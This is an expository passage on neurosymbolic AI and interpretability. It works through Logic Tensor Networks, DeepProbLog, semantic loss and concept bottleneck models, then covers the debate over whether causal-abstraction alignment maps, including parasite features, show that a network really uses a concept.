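A translator attached to a finished network can change activations for one input, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the change does not carry over to the next input. In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez argue that most methods for explaining a network give people no way to act on what they find. Someone who discovers that an image network confuses two animals can only collect more data and retrain it. They cannot directly specify what should change, and retraining often makes a network forget other things it had learned. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez propose that the user write the correction as a logical rule and that further training make the network follow it, so that the correction lasts.

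A rule used in this way influences the activations h indirectly, by changing the weights that produce them. This requires a way to convert a violation of the rule into a small adjustment to each weight.

### Degrees of truth in Logic Tensor Networks

Logic Tensor Networks work with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, which a probe or a whole neural network can supply for a predicate such as Striped. A rule can then be slightly more or less true, and training can improve it step by step. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, recommend these operations for combining two degrees of truth, a and b:

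- "not a" is 1 − a
- "a and b" is ab
- "a or b" is a + b − ab
- "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab.

Suppose the network gives a photograph Striped 0.9, HorseLike 0.8 and Zebra 0.3. The two conditions of the zebra rule are together true to degree 0.72, and the rule is true to degree 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.50. A small increase in Zebra raises the rule's truth value by 0.72 times that increase. A small increase in Striped lowers it by 0.56 times the increase, and a small increase in HorseLike lowers it by 0.63 times. Training therefore pushes Zebra up, but it also pushes Striped and HorseLike down, because the rule also holds when its conditions are false.

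Suppose Striped comes from a linear probe with the vector w, and the function σ converts the probe's output to a degree of truth. Where that degree of truth is 0.9, the slope of σ is 0.09. The part of the gradient that reaches h through this probe is −0.56 × 0.09 × w, or about −0.05w, which is the direction of the edit that writes "not striped". Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, carries this gradient on to the weights below. So the rule can become truer partly because the network stops detecting stripes that are in the photograph.

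Labels can hold the concepts in place. A Logic Tensor Network treats a label as one more formula, such as "photograph 1 is striped", so the same training signal covers both data and rules. For a rule about all photographs, it combines the degrees of truth a₁, …, aₙ for the individual photographs into

1 − [(1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p]^(1/p).

A larger exponent p gives exceptions more weight. If the rule is fully true for two photographs and true to degree 0.4 for a third, the result is 0.80 with p = 1, 0.65 with p = 2 and 0.46 with p = 10. The same kind of average can combine all the formulas into one satisfaction level, and training minimises 1 minus this level.

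Some of these operations give unusable gradients at the extremes. If a and b are both 0, a small change in either leaves ab at 0, so the gradient is 0. When every photograph satisfies a rule almost perfectly, the slope of the root in the formula above can grow without limit. Badreddine and colleagues fix both problems by moving the values slightly away from 0 or 1 before combining them. As a result, "a and true" no longer equals a exactly.

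Irrelevant photographs cause another difficulty. A photograph of a teapot makes the zebra rule fully true, because a teapot is neither striped nor horse-like, so a large collection of such photographs can hide many failures. A guarded rule avoids this by covering only the objects that meet a condition. In one of the paper's examples, two of three objects meet the condition, and the ordinary rule scores 0.83 while the guarded one scores 0.75. No gradient passes through the guard's yes-or-no selection, so training can't satisfy a guarded zebra rule by lowering the value of Striped.

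After training, the user can ask for the degree of truth of any formula over the same predicates, including formulas not used in training. A high value describes only that network, since another network might satisfy the same rules and give a different answer. To find out whether the rules imply the formula, Badreddine and colleagues propose searching for a counterexample, meaning a set of weights that keeps the rules true to at least degree q while the formula falls below q.

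### Probabilities in DeepProbLog

Fuzzy logic gives odd results for uncertain statements. If Striped is 0.5, then "striped or not striped" gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, even though it must be true. DeepProbLog uses probabilities instead, under which this statement has probability 1. It extends ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, by adding neural predicates, whose probabilities come from a neural network (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*).

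Their standard example is adding two handwritten digits. The network receives two images and training provides only the sum, never the digits themselves. A one-line program defines the sum of the images as the sum of the digits that they show. To answer a question such as "Is the sum 1?", the system goes through these steps:

1. It finds the combinations of digits that would make the answer yes, in this case 0 and 1 or 1 and 0.
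2. The network reads each image and supplies a probability for every digit.
3. The system converts the logical formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications.
4. It runs the circuit, which gives the probability of the answer and its derivative with respect to each of the network's outputs.

A version with only the digits 0 and 1 is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability p₁ = 0.4 of being a 1 and the second image a probability p₂ = 0.3. The four possible readings are:

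| Reading | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 2 |

If the correct sum is 1, the probability of the correct answer is P = 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46. The loss is −ln P, or 0.78. For any weight θ in the network, the chain rule gives

dL/dθ = (dL/dP) × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ)(∂pᵢ/∂θ).

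The program supplies ∂P/∂pᵢ, and ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient of each pᵢ with respect to the network's weights. Initially, ∂P/∂p₁ = 1 − 2p₂ = 0.4 and ∂P/∂p₂ = 1 − 2p₁ = 0.2, so both probabilities rise, but p₁ rises faster. Once p₁ passes 0.5, the derivative for p₂ becomes negative and p₂ falls. If each image has its own score and training updates the scores with a step size of 1, p₂ rises from 0.30 to 0.33 over three steps and then declines. Meanwhile, p₁ keeps rising, and the network eventually classifies the first image as 1 and the second as 0.

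The gradient would be the same if the images really showed 0 and 1, because it depends only on the sum and the network's current guesses. Other examples have to correct the mistake. Pairs with sum 0 or 2 have only one possible reading, so they teach the network what each digit looks like. If every training pair had the sum 1, a network that swapped the two digits throughout would fit the data as well as a correct one, which is a simple example of a reasoning shortcut.

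### Semantic loss

Semantic loss, which Xu and others introduced in 2018, uses the same kind of probability as a penalty added to a network's ordinary loss. For a rule about yes-or-no outputs with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is

−ln Σ Π qᵢ,

where the sum covers every assignment of true and false that satisfies the rule, and qᵢ is pᵢ if the assignment makes output i true and 1 − pᵢ if it makes it false. The rule "exactly one of the two images shows a 1" has the same satisfying assignments as "the sum is 1", so with the probabilities above its semantic loss is also 0.78. The penalty requires no label, which means that photographs nobody has labelled can contribute to it.

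In the fuzzy logic of Logic Tensor Networks, the same rule has a degree of truth of 0.28 + 0.18 − 0.28 × 0.18 = 0.41. The subtraction allows for both cases holding at once, which can't happen here. The derivatives are 0.36 for p₁ and 0.10 for p₂, so in this example fuzzy logic and probability give gradients with the same signs but different sizes.

After training, DeepProbLog still runs the program for each new input, so a user can see which digits the network read and how they led to the sum. With semantic loss, the rule has affected the weights but isn't part of the finished system. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, prefer an explicit symbolic part for this reason. They add that tracing the symbols explains the reasoning but not how the network arrived at the symbols.

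### Learning from a reasoner that has no gradient

Many reasoning programs, such as those that search for a solution to a puzzle, return a definite answer and have no derivatives. They can still train a neural network, because only the network needs gradients and the program can supply the targets it learns from. Marra and colleagues list the opposite view as a misconception.

Abductive learning takes this route. In the two-digit example, the network's most likely reading is (0, 0), which contradicts the sum of 1. The reasoner looks for a reading that agrees with the sum and finds two, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it picks the more probable one, it returns (1, 0). Training then treats these digits as ordinary labels, as if they were certain, although by the network's own estimate they have only a 61% chance of being right (0.28 out of 0.46).

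EM-NeSy, a method from 2026, keeps the uncertainty. The reasoner computes the probability of each symbol given the answer. If the sum is 1, the first image shows a 1 with probability 0.61 and the second with probability 0.39. The network then trains on these probabilities as soft labels. With the usual loss, the push on each image's score is the target minus the current probability, which is 0.61 − 0.40 = 0.21 for the first image and 0.39 − 0.30 = 0.09 for the second. DeepProbLog's chain rule gives the same two numbers. Marra and colleagues report that this equivalence holds in general, as long as the reasoner computes the probabilities exactly.

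Other methods repeatedly call a solver that returns only its best answer. I-MLE, for example, slightly alters the network's scores, records how the solver's answer changes, and estimates a training signal from the differences. All these methods share the ambiguity of the addition example, because the reasoner can only rule out readings that contradict the rules. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on computation and accuracy.

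### A new rule for zebras

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez started with GoogLeNet, an image network already trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They fitted linear probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and equids (the horse family), training each on 150 images of its concept and 150 images without it. They then used the probes and GoogLeNet's own output for "zebra" as predicates in a Logic Tensor Network.

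The formula "every striped equid is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images from ImageNet. The paper interprets this to mean that the network classifies any horse-like object with stripes as a zebra. The truth value alone doesn't establish that, because the formula is also true for every image that doesn't show a striped equid. With p = 1, a value of 0.98 would allow 60 complete failures, so if only 60 of the images showed striped equids, the network could have missed them all. With p = 2, it would allow about one complete failure. The paper gives neither the value of p nor the number of striped equids.

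A single picture makes their interpretation more plausible. The quagga was an animal with a brown, striped coat that is now extinct. The probes recognised it as a striped equid, and the network called it a zebra. To change this, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added two mutually exclusive probes, one for black-and-white objects and one for colourful objects, and wrote a new rule:

Equid ∧ Striped ∧ ¬BlackAndWhite → ¬Zebra.

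Five iterations of further training raised the rule's satisfaction level from 0.09 to 0.94. The quagga's score for "zebra" was now 0.08, while the probes still gave "striped equid" a score of 0.97. If the colour probes were certain that the quagga isn't black and white, the rule's degree of truth for this image would be 1 − 0.97 × 0.08 = 0.92, close to the satisfaction level of 0.94.

This is a clear case of a symbolic rule changing what a trained network does, and the change was quick. For the quagga, the network also didn't take the easy way out of no longer detecting stripes. But several measurements that would show whether the correction was a good one are missing:

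- *Real zebras.* A network that never answers "zebra" satisfies the new rule perfectly. An earlier version of the paper concludes that only black-and-white striped equids now count as zebras, but it gives no score for any of them.
- *Other classes.* ImageNet networks distinguish 1,000 classes, and the paper reports no accuracy for the rest, even though it warns that retraining commonly causes forgetting.
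- *The probes.* Retraining changes the activations that the probes read. The paper checks the stripe and equid probes afterwards on the quagga alone, and it doesn't report the colour probes' scores at all.
- *The images behind 0.09 and 0.94.* Averaged over ordinary photographs, the rule would have started near 1, because few of them show brown striped horses. So the low value came either from a special set of images or from a high p that gives great weight to the worst cases.

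There is also no comparison with a simpler method, such as labelling pictures of brown striped animals "not a zebra" and training on them as usual. With the rule, nobody has to label those pictures by hand. But the colour probes need example images too, so the rule saves less work than it seems to unless many rules use the same probes.

### Rules about fairness

*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* summarises earlier work in which Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used rules to make predictions fairer. They used three real-world datasets, for predicting income, credit risk and reoffending. They first looked for unequal treatment with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. They then sorted men and women into classes by the risk the model assigned them. For each class, they added the rule that a woman in it defaults on credit if and only if a man in it does.

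The rule need not hold for every pair of people. The system averages over all pairs, so training moves the model towards predicting defaults equally often for both groups within a risk class. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report that the models met the fairness measures and still classified as well as the best existing methods, but the summary gives no figures. Because the rule refers only to known groups and the model's outputs, these experiments support the claim that rules can shape behaviour but provide little evidence about translating concepts to and from activations.

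### Letting people correct the concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes the concepts part of the network. One part of the network turns a photograph into scores for named concepts, such as "striped" and "horse-like". The other part computes the final answer from these scores alone. People supply training labels for both the concepts and the answer. The design goes back to Koh and others (2020).

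As in a network built from rules, people can read or set each concept directly. Suppose the second part is the zebra neuron from earlier, with weights of 4 and a bias of −6. If a photograph taken at dusk scores 0.2 for "striped" and 0.95 for "horse-like", the output is σ(−1.4) = 0.20. If a user who can see the stripes changes 0.2 to 1, the output becomes σ(1.8) = 0.86. The model passes the behavioural test because its final answer depends only on the concept values.

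A correction of this kind applies to only one photograph. To prevent the same mistake in future, someone has to add the corrected scores to the training data and continue training. Marra and colleagues mention this as a possible use of such corrections. In the quagga experiment, by contrast, one rule was meant to apply to all animals of a certain kind.

The main drawback is the need for concept supervision. Someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance and label many examples, whereas digit addition in DeepProbLog needs only the sums as labels. Later versions use language models and models trained on captioned images to choose and attach the concept names automatically. Marra and colleagues warn that these versions may inherit the mistakes of the models that supply the names. Concept scores can also carry information beyond what their names describe (concept leakage), so changing a score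 may do more than the user intended.

### Less data, longer inputs and wrong labels

The best numbers on what a rule saves come from digit addition. Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a plain image network that had to pick the right sum from the 19 possibilities. The figures are percentages of correct sums:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
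| 3,000 | 92.2 | 78.3 |
| 300 | 67.2 | 23.6 |

With 3,000 pairs, DeepProbLog did almost as well as the plain network with 30,000. The plain network has to learn the sums for 100 digit combinations, while DeepProbLog's network only has to recognize ten digits. With 300 pairs, the results varied widely between runs, with a reported spread of 25 percentage points around the average.

The comparison favours DeepProbLog in one respect, because its program already contains the definition of addition, while the plain network has to learn it. The gain therefore reflects the value of supplying the rule in advance. A fairer baseline would be a digit classifier trained on labelled digits, with ordinary addition applied to its outputs. It would also include the rule, but it would require digit labels, which DeepProbLog does not need.

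The rule also extends to inputs unlike those in training. Manhaeve and colleagues took the digit network trained on single-digit sums and, without further training, used it in a program that adds two-digit numbers. The program got 93.4% of the sums right. This is about as expected, because the network's score of 97.2% on pairs of digits implies that it reads roughly 98.6% of single digits correctly, which gives it about a 94.5% chance of reading four digits correctly. A plain network trained directly on two-digit sums reached 60.9% with 15,000 examples and only 1.3% with 1,500.

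In another experiment, researchers supplied most of a sorting program and left a network to decide only whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error, though here, too, people had written the part that generalises. Marra and colleagues cite similar results for other systems, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more disks than in training. But they describe the broader claim, that rules could allow smaller models trained on less data to suffice, as a research hypothesis.

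A program can also include rules for how the data might be wrong. Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the training labels, which were sums, with random numbers. With 60% of the labels replaced, the plain network's accuracy fell to 52.7%, while DeepProbLog reached 92.9%. They then added a rule that a label may be random, with a probability that the system learns. With 80% of the labels replaced, this version reached 73.2%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary DeepProbLog and 8.8% for the plain network, and it estimated the share of random labels as 80.3%.

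Rules don't always give networks enough signal to start learning from. In one task, each image showed two different coins, the label indicated only whether they landed on the same side, and each of two networks had to learn to read one coin. Of 100 runs, 56 found no solution and only 11 found the intended one. Most of the rest had swapped heads with tails or one coin with the other. When the researchers also gave the side of one coin for ten images, 92% of runs found the intended solution. A few concept labels may therefore help more than many more answer labels, at least when the answers carry so little information about the concepts.

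### What the rules cost

Exact reasoning over probabilities can become very slow. A sum of 8 from two digits has nine possible readings, a sum of 63 from two two-digit numbers has 64, and every further digit multiplies the count by about ten. DeepProbLog avoids listing every reading separately because its circuits share common parts. It also reuses circuits, so single-digit addition needs only 19, one for each sum. For that task, building a circuit took 0.01 seconds on average and running it together with the network took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game, the largest program in the paper, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds.

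In the worst case, the size of a circuit grows exponentially with the size of the formula, and the underlying counting problem is #P-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. Marra and colleagues describe several ways around this. Some methods sample a few readings instead of considering all of them, some calculate upper and lower bounds and stop when these are close enough, and some train a second network to imitate the reasoner. Each gives up some accuracy or some guarantee. One approximate method handles several thousand interacting amino acids in protein design, so the difficulty of exact reasoning doesn't limit every system of this kind. Logic Tensor Networks avoid the counting problem because evaluating a fuzzy formula takes only a few multiplications and additions per object, but they don't compute the actual probability, as the value of 0.41 for the sum rule showed.

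Wrong rules are a more basic risk. Marra and colleagues note that incorrect or overly strict constraints can make a model worse or pull its solutions away from the data. The zebra rule, for example, misclassifies the horse in a striped rug. Suppose the network can recognise such horses, they are labelled as not zebras, and "striped" and "horse-like" stay fixed at 1. Let z be the network's probability for "zebra". The label contributes −ln(1 − z) to the loss, and a semantic loss with weight λ contributes −λ ln z. The total is lowest at z = λ/(1 + λ). If the rule and the label have equal weight (λ = 1), the network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.5 for an animal that it could have classified correctly. With λ = 3, that probability rises to 0.75.

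If "striped" isn't fixed, the network can instead satisfy both the rule and the label by learning not to classify rugs as striped. The name then no longer matches what the network detects, as happened with the zebra neuron that began to respond to tigers, and the change also affects any other rule that uses "striped".

### A penalty in training or a check in use

A penalty makes violations less common but can't rule them out. With a satisfaction level of 0.94, some images could still break the rule completely, and that level doesn't guarantee anything about images the network hasn't seen. Marra and colleagues therefore distinguish encouraging a model to comply from enforcing compliance. A separate layer can enforce a rule by checking each output as the system runs and blocking or repairing any that breaks it. In systems that choose actions, this layer is called a shield, and it can also work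 during training, when trying a dangerous action could do real harm.

For the quagga, such a check would have been easy to build because the probes already existed. A short program could have withheld the answer "zebra" whenever they detected a striped equid that isn't black and white. GoogLeNet's weights would have stayed the same, with no risk of forgetting other classes or changing what the probes read. The advantage of retraining is that the finished network can run without the probes or the rule. In digit addition, a check can't replace training, because there is no digit reader to check until one has been trained on the sums. The case for letting symbols shape learning is therefore strongest when the concepts have no labels of their own.

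A check is only as reliable as the symbols it receives. If the colour probe wrongly labels a quagga black and white, the answer "zebra" passes because it still satisfies the formal rule. Checks can also take a lot of computation, since training can use a rough approximation of the reasoning but a guarantee usually can't. Where a complete guarantee isn't feasible, Marra and colleagues suggest settling for a bound on the probability of a violation, or a guarantee that holds only under stated operating conditions.

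## Whether a successful mapping shows that the network uses the concept

A concept bottleneck model has to use its concepts, because its final answer depends on nothing else. An ordinary network may not use a concept even if researchers can train a translator to detect it in the network's activations. A translator that detects "striped" may be reading a concept the network already uses, or it may be computing the concept from other information in the activations.

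An intervention can succeed even when the network does not use the concept, because the translator that changes the activation is also a trained function. Recent experiments have produced perfect intervention scores in networks that have learned nothing. Many researchers had turned to interventions because they had the same worry about probes. They reasoned that a network must be using a concept if changing an activation changes the output exactly as the concept implies.

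### Swapping one intermediate value

Much of this debate uses causal abstraction, a framework that compares a network with an algorithm whose intermediate values are named. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if some map from the network's states to the algorithm's states ensures that changing an intermediate value in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

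A common test case is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes L, which is 1 if the items in the first pair match and 0 otherwise, computes R the same way for the second pair, and answers "yes" if L = R.

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, called the base and the source. Suppose the base is A A B C, with L = 1 and R = 0, and the source is D E F F, with L = 0 and R = 1. The answer to each is "no". If the algorithm runs on the base but takes L from the source, both values are 0 and the answer becomes "yes". A network that uses L should also switch to "yes" when it receives the source's L, even though neither input normally produces that answer.

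Suppose a layer with two neurons computes h = (L − R, L + R), and the network answers "yes" when the first number is 0. The network solves the task perfectly, but neither neuron holds L. The base gives the activation (1,1) and the source gives (−1,1). An alignment map φ is an invertible function that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, which may match the algorithm's values better. The map φ(h) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₂ − h₁)/2) recovers (L, R), so the base becomes (1,0) and the source becomes (0,1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0,0), which φ⁻¹ turns back into the activation (0,0).

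| What comes from the source | New h | Output | Correct over all 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| first neuron | (−1,1) | no | 8 |
| second neuron | (1,1) | no | 8 |
| first coordinate of φ(h) | (0,0) | yes | 16 |

The 16 combinations pair each of the four possible values of (L, R) for the base with each of the four for the source. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. It is 50% for either neuron, no better than guessing, and 100% with φ.

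### One map for reading and writing

An alignment map φ serves as both a read map and a write map. One reads L by applying φ and looking at the first coordinate, and writes L by replacing that coordinate and applying φ⁻¹. Both round trips succeed for any invertible φ, because φ(φ⁻¹(z)) = z and φ⁻¹(φ(h)) = h, so only the behavioural test can fail.

Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced, finds φ by training:

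1. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates of φ(h) should hold each intermediate value.
2. The algorithm runs on many pairs of base and source inputs, with one or more values swapped, and supplies the correct answer for each pair.
3. The network runs on the same pairs, with the corresponding coordinates swapped through φ.
4. Gradient descent adjusts φ to make the algorithm's answer more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed.

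Finally, the researcher measures interchange-intervention accuracy on pairs that weren't in the training set. In the original method, φ is an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect the space. This restriction matters because φ is trained on the behavioural test, so a more flexible φ could learn to pass the test without matching what the network does.

### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

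Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on φ, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give that answer.
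- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's values and still have a spare one in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

These conditions are mild. The group proves that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second, if they compute with unlimited precision. The third can fail in principle, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every token.

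The proof constructs φ explicitly. The inputs are countable, so each can have its own number. In a layer with two coordinates, φ could map the activation for input 3 to (3,3) and the activation for input 7 to (7,7). Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, and therefore determines L, R and anything else the algorithm might compute from it.

An interchange with input 3 as the base and input 7 as the source produces the code (7,3). No input has this code, so φ⁻¹(7,3) is not yet defined. The code determines the algorithm's answer, which uses one value from input 7 and the rest from input 3. The proof therefore defines φ⁻¹(7,3) as some unused activation from which the network gives that answer. There are always enough unused activations, because each answer has a continuous region of activations that produce it and φ needs only countably many. The proof repeats this construction for each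 layer.

In this construction, φ works as a lookup table. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer, and φ supplies everything else the mapping needs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez found the same problem in their semantic encodings, which become trivial if the mapping from states to interpretations is arbitrary.

This leads to what the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss a concept that the network encodes non-linearly, but an unrestricted map can find any concept in any network. There is no accepted principle for deciding how flexible the map should be.

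### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem proves that a suitable φ exists, but training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training small networks on hierarchical equality and comparing three kinds of map: the neurons as they are, an orthogonal matrix, and a reversible neural network, which can bend the space but is still invertible. With the orthogonal matrix, accuracy for L and R was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which could suggest that the network had already merged the two values by then. With the reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the results no longer indicated where the values are stored.

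They then tried networks with random weights. The most complex map still reached more than 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, although the untrained networks couldn't do the task. No map worked for one algorithm, which copies the first item unchanged and computes everything else in a single step. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed around 50%. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the item and that the reversible network was too small to use it.

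The second task is indirect object identification. For example, in a sentence where Juana and Kristi find something, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The example is ABBA, so replacing its value with one from an ABAB sentence should change the answer to "Kristi". The group tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models saved at many stages of training.

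Only the two larger models learned the task, yet with non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they don't solve the task. They can still score 100% because interchange-intervention accuracy measures only the answers a model gives after activations are swapped, and the map used for the swap can make those answers correct even if the model can't do the task on its own.

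The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training to the end. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and a linear map came close only once the model was fully trained. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's. The group is inclined to take this as a sign that the model encodes the order of the names linearly, but says it can't justify that intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

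### Keeping the map linear

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. How much this restriction would miss depends on how often networks use non-linear codes. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but they knew of no pretrained language model in which a non-linear code plays a demonstrated causal role. Some concepts need several dimensions. For example, language models place the days of the week on a circle, but a linear map can still isolate the plane that contains it.

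Linear maps can also supply a concept that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Parasite Features* with a made-up grammar rule that a man takes "is" and a woman takes "are". No competent language model follows this rule. The paper's thought experiment adds to such a model one neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. The neuron can't affect the output, but an alignment map can still use it.

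An activation with two numbers, h = (d, s), shows how. Let d be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The rest of the network ignores d and outputs "is" when s is negative and "are" when s is positive. Every subject is singular, so a man gives (−1,−1) and a woman gives (1,−1). The invertible linear map φ(h) = (d, s − d) gives the man the code (−1,0) and the woman the code (1,−2). Replacing the man's first coordinate with the woman's produces (1,0), which φ⁻¹ turns into the activation (1,1), and the network outputs "are". The opposite swap produces the activation (−1,−3) and the output "is". Every swap between a man and a woman therefore follows the made-up rule.

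The map reads gender from a direction that the network ignores and writes it into the direction that controls the verb. The paper calls the result a parasite feature. Its theorem states when an invertible linear map can do this. One direction must separate the inputs by the feature, and another must control the output. Inputs of the same kind must not differ too much along the separating direction, because the map also passes those differences on to the output.

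Orthogonal maps reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. In the example, an orthogonal map that swaps one coordinate can raise s by at most 1, from −1 to 0, which isn't enough to produce "are". But the paper also proves a version of its theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions.

### A carried one that may not be there

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the made-up grammar rule in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b. A plain rotation had some effect, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates worked much better. This example would not mislead anyone, because no researcher would propose such a rule. The same method also found a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

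The sum 27 + 64 = 91 carries a one from the ones column, while 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. Replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should therefore change 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of such sums, yet earlier attempts to find the carry with rotations failed. An attempt with a slightly more flexible map succeeded, with the best results at layer 20.

The group gives three reasons to think that this carry is a parasite:

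- *Geometry.* The direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one is perpendicular to the direction that changes the answer by ten. For real agreement between subject and verb, the two directions can line up.
- *Removal.* Deleting the two dimensions that the map uses lowers accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions leaves it at about 99.1%.
- *Other numbers.* The same kind of map can make the carry change the answer by amounts other than ten.

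The last result is the most persuasive, because ordinary addition does not involve a carry that adds, say, three. The removal result is weaker, because networks can compensate for deleted parts and a refitted probe might find another copy of the carry elsewhere in the same layer. The paper acknowledges that the model may also compute a carry in a non-linear form that the map missed.

Aleksandar Makelov and others had already raised part of this problem in 2024, when they described interventions that combine a direction with no effect on the output and a dormant direction that controls it. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that using a direction with no effect of its own isn't automatically a fault, since a genuine representation may partly overlap with such directions. *Parasite Features* accepts that point and instead requires that the two directions be causally unrelated in the network's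 normal operation. This criterion is reasonable, but the paper doesn't define "unrelated" formally. The judgement is easy for gender and verb number, but for the carry it depends on evidence like the three results above, so there is still room to disagree about whether the directions are unrelated.

### Controls for a flexible map

A second reply is to penalize complexity, so that a more flexible map must also be more accurate. Research on probes has tried this in several ways, for instance by counting the bits needed to describe the probe together with its errors. This works well against lookup tables, since a thousand inputs give 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs, and a table needs an entry for each. It works less well if the map has learned the algorithm itself, because "ABAB or ABBA" is a very short rule and a map that computes it from the names could also be short. There is also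 no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy.

Control tasks avoid the need for an exchange rate by measuring what a map can do on its own. For probes, Hewitt and Liang used random labels. An alignment map needs a made-up rule, such as making the network output an arbitrary word when the names appear in the order ABAB. Suppose a linear map scores 95% on the real algorithm and 55% on the made-up one, while a non-linear map scores 100% and 98%. The linear result is better evidence, despite its lower score on the real algorithm. Aryaman Arora and others adapted control tasks to interventions in 2024. The gender rule also works as a control, and its success shows that even a modest linear map can be too flexible.

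Another control is to test the mapping on a random, untrained network. The eight-layer map fails this control because it does as well before training as after it. But the control may miss parasite features. A trained language model has a clean direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural, and a random one may not, so a parasite feature could depend on training even if the model doesn't use it.

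Researchers can also test the map on new combinations. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map failed on the new names, so its earlier success on unseen sentences had depended on familiar names. In a comparable test, McCoy and colleagues' fitted formula worked in most cases on word-role pairs that they had left out, which is evidence against a lookup table. However, a parasite feature can also pass this test. In the two-number example, φ works for every new man or woman because both directions keep their meaning.

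None of these replies settles the question alone. Testing on new combinations reveals memorisation. Testing on random networks reveals maps that do the task themselves, and testing with made-up rules can reveal them too. Using only linear maps is still a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee that a successful map shows the network uses the concept.

### Checking the network's own weights

Evidence that doesn't involve a trained write map is harder to dismiss. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, obtained such evidence from a very small transformer that they trained to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model. In a hidden Markov model, a process moves at random between unseen states, and each state produces visible symbols with certain probabilities. One candidate algorithm predicts the next symbol from only the last few, using a fixed linear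 formula.

A linear probe R could recover the last eight symbols from the activations after the attention step, but that shows only that the activations contained the information. Theory also gives the best linear formula, W_th, for predicting from eight symbols. If the network recovers the symbols and then applies this formula, its output weights W should be close to W_th R. The two matrices were almost identical. The researchers had fitted R to the symbols and taken W_th from theory, so the match could not have come from fitting either one to W.

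This kind of check is easiest when a single linear step connects the activation to the output, as in that network. In large pretrained models, Dai and colleagues had to rely on probes and interventions again. They report that early layers contain information about the algorithm, but later computation bypasses that information, so a concept can be easy to read at a layer where changing it has no effect.

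### Training the network to pass

Unlike distributed alignment search, which adjusts only the map, interchange intervention training, which Geiger and others described in 2022, adjusts the network. Researchers fix the map in advance, for instance by assigning L to one particular neuron. The loss measures how far the network's output after a swap is from the algorithm's answer, and researchers can add it to the ordinary training loss.

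The two-neuron network for hierarchical equality would have to change under this training. With L assigned to the first neuron, the swap in the example gives (−1,1), and the network outputs "no" while the algorithm outputs "yes". The gradient of this error reaches both the weights that compute the neuron and the weights that use it. One solution is a network that computes h = (L, R) and compares the two numbers.

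The swaps create activations that never occur with ordinary data. The network in the first section had two numbers that always agreed, and its output depended only on the second. Copying the first number from a zebra input into the activations for a plain horse gives (1,0). The algorithm's output is then "zebra", but the network outputs "not zebra". Training on the swaps can correct this mismatch, which would never affect an ordinary loss.

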